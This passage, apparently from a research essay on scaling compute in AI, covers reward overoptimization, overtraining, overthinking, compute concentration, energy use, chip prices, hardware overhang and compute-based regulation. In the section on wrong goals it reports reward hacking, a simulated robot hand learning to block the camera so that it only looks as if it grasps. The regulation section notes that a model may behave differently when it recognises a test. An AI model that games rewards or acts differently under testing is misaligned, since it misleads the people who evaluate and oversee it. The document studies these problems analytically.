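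Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the gain by only 41%. A plain logarithm fitted some results about as well, but linear growth fitted badly. A developer with little preference data should therefore stop the search early. Collecting more data allows a harder search, but the returns soon become small.

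The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate it.

### When wrong answers pass the tests

Testing code by running it is usually more reliable than asking a reward model, but a wrong program can pass if the tests are incomplete. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that was supposed to pick out the positive numbers from a list. It passed tests that contained only whole numbers but gave wrong results for decimals.

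If a model keeps trying until an answer passes a fixed set of tests, it solves the easy problems within a few attempts. Later attempts therefore go to hard problems, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose there are 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. Each attempt at an easy problem has a 50% chance of being right, and each attempt at a hard one has a 0.1% chance. An attempt at either kind has a 1% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. The user accepts the first answer that passes, gaining one point if it is right and losing four if it is wrong.

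| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 1.0 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 46.4 | 2.9 | 34.8 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 5.7 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 52.1 | 31.4 | −73.5 |

Going from four attempts to 100 adds about six right answers and 28 wrong ones. The user would do best to stop after four attempts, even if computation were free.

Stroebl and colleagues found much the same with real models. They used a standard set of short programming problems and checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of hidden tests. When they counted the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. The best number depends on how the code is used, because a programmer who reviews every line can tolerate more wrong programs than a company that installs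 the code automatically.

Faulty tests also limit how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one by making more attempts. If 80% of the weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct, it cannot match a model that is correct 90% of the time on its first attempt. In the experiments, weaker models were more likely to produce incorrect programs that passed.

Better checkers remove this limit, and Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested models on writing programs together with proofs that the programs met their specifications. Results for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude 4.5 models kept improving as inference compute grew by several orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off.

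### Training for too long

Reusing text helps for only around 16 passes, according to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025). *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows that further passes can do harm, because the model starts to memorise the text. A model trained for 100 passes reached its lowest loss on new text, 4.015, after the 16th. Its loss then rose for the rest of training and ended well above where it was after a single pass. The dataset was about a fortieth of the size DeepMind's rule recommends for the model.

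Developers can delay this kind of overfitting, for example with weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and makes it harder for the model to fit the quirks of particular examples. In experiments with 200 million tokens, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. With enough compute, training several small models and averaging their predictions also worked better than training one larger model.

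Pretraining on more new text can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters whose developers had published copies from various points in its pretraining. After the copies were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. The last 0.7 trillion tokens had taken about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

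Before fine-tuning, the model had kept improving as pretraining continued. Springer and colleagues concluded that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to later changes. They tested this by adding random noise to the parameters of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained on more tokens, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training.

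Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the problem to the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the amount of knowledge lost in fine-tuning jumped just when its developers began lowering the rate. In the OLMo comparison, the later copy had trained on more tokens and at a lower rate, so either difference could have caused the result.

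This probably isn't the whole explanation. In their experiments with smaller models, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and the runs with more tokens still produced more sensitive models. But those runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the experiments do not fully separate the two causes.

Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate for fine-tuning that still teaches the new task well, and suggest lowering the rate less during pretraining. According to *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), switching gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning also helps, as does continuing to mix in some of the pretraining text.

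It is unclear how much the problem affects large models. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and Rofin and colleagues mostly used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. OLMo-1B had trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 430 for the larger model. If the problem depends on that ratio, it is most likely to affect small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

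### When larger models do worse

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that when training repeats a fixed amount of text, the penalty for a small dataset grows with the size of the model. A larger model has more capacity to memorise the text. The usual scaling formula predicts the same penalty for every model size because it has separate terms for parameters and data.

A small dataset can cancel out the advantage of a larger model. In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) trained five sizes of the same neural network, from 2.6 million to 57 million parameters, to find rooftop solar panels in fewer than 9,000 drone photographs from Madagascar. The smallest scored 0.459 on a 0-to-1 measure of how accurately a model finds objects. Only the second-smallest scored higher, at 0.464, and the gap was smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

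Using larger images helped more than adding parameters. Increasing the image size from 416 to 1,280 pixels raised the smallest network's score from 0.422 to 0.459. Larger images take more computation to process, so extra compute was useful when it went toward visual detail.

However, all five networks used the same training settings, and the larger ones might have done better with stronger protection against overfitting, such as the increased weight decay that worked for language models. The networks had also learned first from everyday photographs, which hardly helped them recognise solar panels from the air. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi do not claim that their result holds for other kinds of network or other places.

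Some larger language models have done worse than smaller ones on certain tasks, even with plenty of training text. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest whose results Ian McKenzie and colleagues published in 2023, invited people to find tasks where this happens. In one winning task, the model had to end a famous saying differently from usual. Larger models had memorized the saying better and were more likely to give the familiar ending. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as larger models using their extra capacity to imitate undesirable patterns or follow misleading clues.

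Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the contest's 11 winning tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters. On six of them, performance fell as models grew and then recovered in the largest. Performance on four others still declined. Wei and colleagues suggested that, on the six tasks that recovered, medium-sized models could detect a misleading clue but not disregard it. A downward trend among existing models is therefore weak evidence that still larger ones will do worse.

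### Reasoning past the right answer

Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from a right answer. Gema and colleagues asked models to count items, such as an apple and an orange, in questions that also included irrelevant details, such as statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it improved with longer reasoning when the distractions were code.

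In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, of which hours of study was the most predictive. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predicted little. Giving the models examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning by asking for a particular amount, or by letting the model answer five times and comparing its shorter and longer attempts. The second method can exaggerate the harm from longer reasoning, because a model that makes an early mistake may write more while trying to recover. On logic puzzles, performance declined much more consistently with the second method. But Claude Opus 4 also did worse on the fruit questions when the researchers asked for more reasoning, so early mistakes cannot explain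 the whole effect.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, and performance did not decline this way on standard arithmetic tests. Longer reasoning also did little harm on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, so the faults that come with larger models seem to differ from those that come with longer reasoning.

The same amount of extra reasoning can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Suppose each extra round corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. Accuracy then moves towards 10/(10 + 2), or about 83%, wherever it starts. It would rise towards that level from 30% on hard questions and fall towards it from 98% on easy ones.

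Two 2026 papers found a similar pattern. *When More Thinking Hurts* reports that additional reasoning began to hurt results at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. In *To Think or Not to Think*, reasoning length mattered mainly for questions the model solved only some of the time. On those, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in a typical correct answer, or slightly shorter.

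In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six openly available models wrote about 8,300 tokens of reasoning per question, and on average 64% of those tokens came after accuracy had peaked. Most of the later steps had no effect, but those that did were increasingly likely to do harm. However, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that more reasoning still helped on average, so simply cutting it short could make results worse, even though the models often reached a right answer and then abandoned it. Stopping at the first right answer would give better results, but a program would already need to know the answer to tell when to stop.

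Newer commercial models have given mixed results:

| Test | Model | Change in compute | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about office documents | GPT-5.5 | About twice as much, from light to heavy reasoning | Almost none (59.1–59.8% across four settings) |
| Questions about office documents | Claude Opus 4.7 | Extra reasoning when the model judges it useful | Up 2.1 points |
| Judging scientific ideas | GPT-5.2 | Higher limit on messages | From 17.9% to 40.1% |
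| Judging scientific ideas | Claude Opus 4.5 | Higher limit on messages | From 16.7% to 41.2% |

The first two rows come from *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) and the others from *Proof of Time* (2026). The large gains came from letting models take more steps on a task, which is different from making them think longer before a single answer. None of these tests repeats the fruit questions, so they do not show whether newer models have overcome that weakness.

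Combining several answers can also make results worse. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3.7% in accuracy when several samples of its reasoning were combined. Majority voting can have this effect when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of five attempts is right only 32% of the time.

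Better training can remove some of these faults. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio language models that performed worse when they reasoned for longer. After the researchers trained the models with rewards for good reasoning as well as correct answers, longer reasoning helped, up to a point.

### When the goal is wrong

If developers can measure the result they want, extra compute doesn't have to do lasting harm. When loss on new text starts to rise, they can go back to an earlier checkpoint, which wastes the extra compute but recovers the better model. They can also fine-tune several copies of a model and keep the best, or test how much reasoning a task needs.

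This doesn't work if they are measuring the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment covered only the gap between the reward model and the judgements it learned from. Those judgements can also differ from what people want. In an earlier experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips in which it seemed to be grasping a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, which only looked like grasping.

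A million more comparisons of the same videos would not have fixed this. The reward model would have become better at predicting which clips people chose, and so would have rewarded the trick more reliably. The researchers needed different information, such as a view from a second camera.

Even a perfect proof checker cannot correct a badly stated goal. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a program that sorts a list, but the formal specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, so the checker will correctly accept the proof. More compute may only help the model find this useless solution sooner. The programmer has to add the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input.

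## What more compute costs and who controls it

Using more compute has drawbacks even when it makes a model better, and many of them affect people who had no say in how the compute was used.

### From public laboratories to companies

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with more than 50 times Summit's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 such systems. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%.

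The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, because many owners publish little about their machines. The researchers think the shares are still broadly right, though industry's may be higher than the dataset shows, since Google says little about where it uses its own AI chips.

The leading public supercomputers also grew during these years, by 1.9-fold a year, but the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, that difference widens the gap between them about eightfold. The United States has about 75% of the total computing power and China 15%, though researchers elsewhere can rent some of the machines in those two countries through the cloud.

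### What researchers can still afford

A modest amount of compute is cheap to rent. At $2 per chip-hour, renting eight modern AI chips for a weekend costs about $770, and repeating all the experiments from the original transformer paper would cost about $56. A training run as large as GPT-3's would cost roughly $440,000, which a big research grant could cover. The 100-day run in the earlier example would cost $48 million.

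The high cost of large runs makes it hard for outsiders to check what companies say about their models. For example, the academic study that tested algorithms one by one had to extrapolate from very small models. METR could study Anthropic's progress in detail only because the company gave METR's researchers access.

Saphra and colleagues argue that gaps in access to compute are often temporary. KenLM, a language-modeling toolkit, helped a university group overtake commercial translation systems in 2013. When Google released the language model BERT in 2018, many small academic groups considered it out of reach, but a few years later it ran on an ordinary MacBook. Universities can also pool resources to build large public models.

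These examples show that researchers can catch up with an old system, which is easier than catching up with the current leaders. Saphra and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier gap closed only because many people worked on it, and that the compute used for the largest models has grown much faster than hardware has improved. In machine translation, companies soon reached the limits of the available hardware, whereas companies today keep buying more of it.

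Saphra and colleagues also advise small groups to develop efficient algorithms, since a method that works on cheap hardware can usually be used on a large cluster. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller at low compute, so a group with a few GPUs might overlook a new architecture whose advantage also grows with compute.

### Electricity

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to The News International's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*. Their demand rose by 17% in 2025, and that of AI-focused data centres by 50%, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported by Jones (2026) in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*.

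The IEA now expects data centres to use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Its April 2025 forecast was 945 terawatt-hours, slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption and about 3% of the world's, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Both forecasts include data centres that stream films or store photographs. Consumption by AI-focused data centres should roughly triple by 2030, and equipment shortages make much faster growth less likely, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

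A short answer uses very little electricity. An H100 draws about 1,400 watts, including cooling. At 40% utilisation, it would take two seconds to write a 1,000-token answer with the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. That uses 0.8 watt-hours, as much as a 2-kilowatt kettle uses in 1.4 seconds. If a billion people each asked ten such questions a day, the answers would use about 2.8 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.3% of the forecast for 2030.

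The real figure could be several times higher, because chips often run at lower utilisation when models answer questions. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before answering would use about 40 watt-hours, and a team of agents may work for hours. These long tasks, along with training and research, are therefore a bigger concern for AI's electricity use than short questions.

The energy needed for each AI task is falling, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, but companies are adding compute faster than energy efficiency is improving. In the supercomputer dataset, performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year while the leading systems' performance grew 2.5-fold, so their power needs roughly doubled each year.

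The global share is also a poor guide to the effect on a particular town. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, the same as 250,000 households use. If the trend continued, the leading site in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main limit on further growth, and think companies may respond by spreading training runs over several sites.

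### Investment and the price of a phone

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*) and about 0.6% of world GDP. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

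If AI earns less than these companies hope, their shareholders will lose money. Worries about the spending helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). But shareholders chose that risk and will profit if the investment succeeds.

Demand for AI chips affects people who buy phones and computers, because AI chips need a lot of memory. AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available capacity for making memory chips, according to the market researcher IDC, cited in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). IDC considers AI data centres the main reason for falling phone and computer sales. It expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026, to $586, and by a further 16.5% in 2027. *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价*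 (驱动之家, 2026) reports that computer prices rose by about 20% in the first three quarters of 2026.

The rise in the average price overstates the increase for any particular phone, because the average also rises when cheap models disappear. IDC expects the major brands to raise their prices by 10–30%. The disappearance of cheap models may be the worst part for people with little money. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC forecasts only about 180 million in 2027. iPhone shipments, by contrast, should hardly fall.

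High prices encourage manufacturers to build more memory factories, so the shortage should eventually end. Gangwar writes that IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, partly because new capacity will probably go to AI and other servers first.

### Scaling up before safeguards are ready

Abundant compute may also leave less time to make a new AI system safe. Suppose researchers discover a much better way to train models. If the largest clusters are too small to use it fully, companies will need years to build bigger ones, and people can study the models trained in the meantime. If big enough clusters already exist, a company might train a far more capable model within weeks. AI safety researchers call this second situation a hardware overhang.

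The chips that train a model can then run many copies of it. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s could generate about 500 tokens a second with the 400-billion-parameter model. The 10,000 chips that trained it could therefore run half a million copies, each generating ten tokens a second. Colossus 2 could run 75 million, ignoring limits on memory. If the model could do dangerous work, such as breaking into computer systems, its copies could do a lot of it immediately.

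The history of the transformer partly supports the argument. GPT-3 came three years after the first transformer, once OpenAI had access to a much larger cluster. In 2026, someone who invents an equally good design might already work for a company with enough chips.

One objection is that new methods seldom work at full size immediately. Researchers spent some of the three years between the transformer and GPT-3 learning how to train large models. Companies also rarely leave their best chips idle, so a new method has to compete with existing work for them. But that is weak protection, because a company could quickly move chips from other research to a promising discovery.

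Another objection is that trying to slow AI down could create an overhang. If governments froze the size of training runs for two years while companies kept buying chips, developers might then increase training compute 25-fold at once instead of fivefold each year. Some people conclude that steady growth is safer. But companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use more of them for training, and the current heavy spending funds the factories that will make future chips. Nobody has tried such a freeze, so we do not know which effect would be larger.

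### Why regulators count FLOP

Compute is convenient to regulate. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. Large clusters are also expensive and hard to hide, and only a few companies make the chips. The concentration of ownership that keeps universities out also gives regulators fewer owners to inspect.

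But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little risk and that some trained with much less could be dangerous. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. The company had described that figure as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss powerful models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

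Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

Lowering a compute threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, may not help for long. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, that will happen in one year. The lower threshold also covers many more developers, because a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.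 Many of those models will probably be unremarkable by then.

The disclosure could also weaken international agreements. Under one proposal, Plan A, countries would publish their new algorithms, and monitoring of large clusters would stop anyone from secretly using those algorithms. The LessWrong user backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train dangerous models. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 290 days.

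Vladimir Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 had needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods might reduce this to 10^26. If so, inspectors could still find the necessary clusters, but would have to look for much smaller ones than before.

### Measuring ability instead

McCandlish argued that rules should also account for what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. These are closer to what regulators care about, but ability is harder to measure than compute. Testers may not think of the right test, and a model may behave differently if it recognises it is being tested.

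OpenAI's Pachocki suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, with developers agreeing not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed shared measurements but objected that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can teach a model unwanted behaviour. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), drawing on Anthropic's response, notes that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

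In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think the limit would be useful but weaker than other proposals. As an example of how a company could cheat, they describe a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly because that text contains Zs. Its measured loss would therefore make it look weaker than it was.

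Regulators could use training compute to decide which developers must run safety tests, and the test results to decide what safeguards a model needs. They would still need another way to find dangerous models below the compute threshold, such as requiring tests of any model that does unusually well on public benchmarks.

### Limiting compute for research

Rules about single training runs also miss the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Tadepalli argues that his explanation of Anthropic's acceleration supports restricting research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes a detailed proposal of this kind. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and no company could use more than a fixed share of its compute to make AI more capable.

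In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts with 64% of its compute on AI research. If it cut that share to 15% and nothing else changed, Greenblatt's formula implies that algorithmic progress would slow to about 52% of its former speed. The version of the formula in which researchers cannot easily replace compute gives 47%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

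The company would keep its chips and use them for customers and safety work. This avoids wasting them but creates an overhang, because the company could return to its old allocation as soon as the cap ended, raising research compute more than fourfold almost immediately.

The cap would also require a definition of capabilities research. A company could describe almost any experiment as safety work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities research and ignoring activities that need little compute. They don't favor the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does, because they want to leave room for safety research and for giving outsiders access to the models.

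### What restrictions would give up

Safety researchers also need large amounts of compute, because results from small models may not hold for large ones. Companies use compute to run classifiers too, which are programs that check conversations for dangerous requests. A cap on all compute would make both uses harder, while a cap on capabilities research alone could let them grow. In one example from Larsen and Dean, reducing capabilities research to 19% of a company's compute lets the shares for other research and for classifiers each rise from 4% to 11%. Researchers might not be able to use that much extra compute well at short notice.

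Restrictions could also delay medical advances. Pilz and colleagues list predicting protein structures, which helps biologists look for new drugs, among the breakthroughs that growing training compute made possible. Most specialised medical systems, such as a network that reads X-rays, need far less than 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would not affect them. But general-purpose models can increasingly help with research in many fields, and slowing their development could delay treatments nobody has thought of yet.

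Suppose a year's delay in new treatments led to a million deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion of them by more than one in 8,000. Someone who takes that danger seriously may readily believe it would. Opponents doubt that a delay would reduce the risk, since a rival country might use the year to catch up. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and they want governments to use it to agree on longer-lasting rules.
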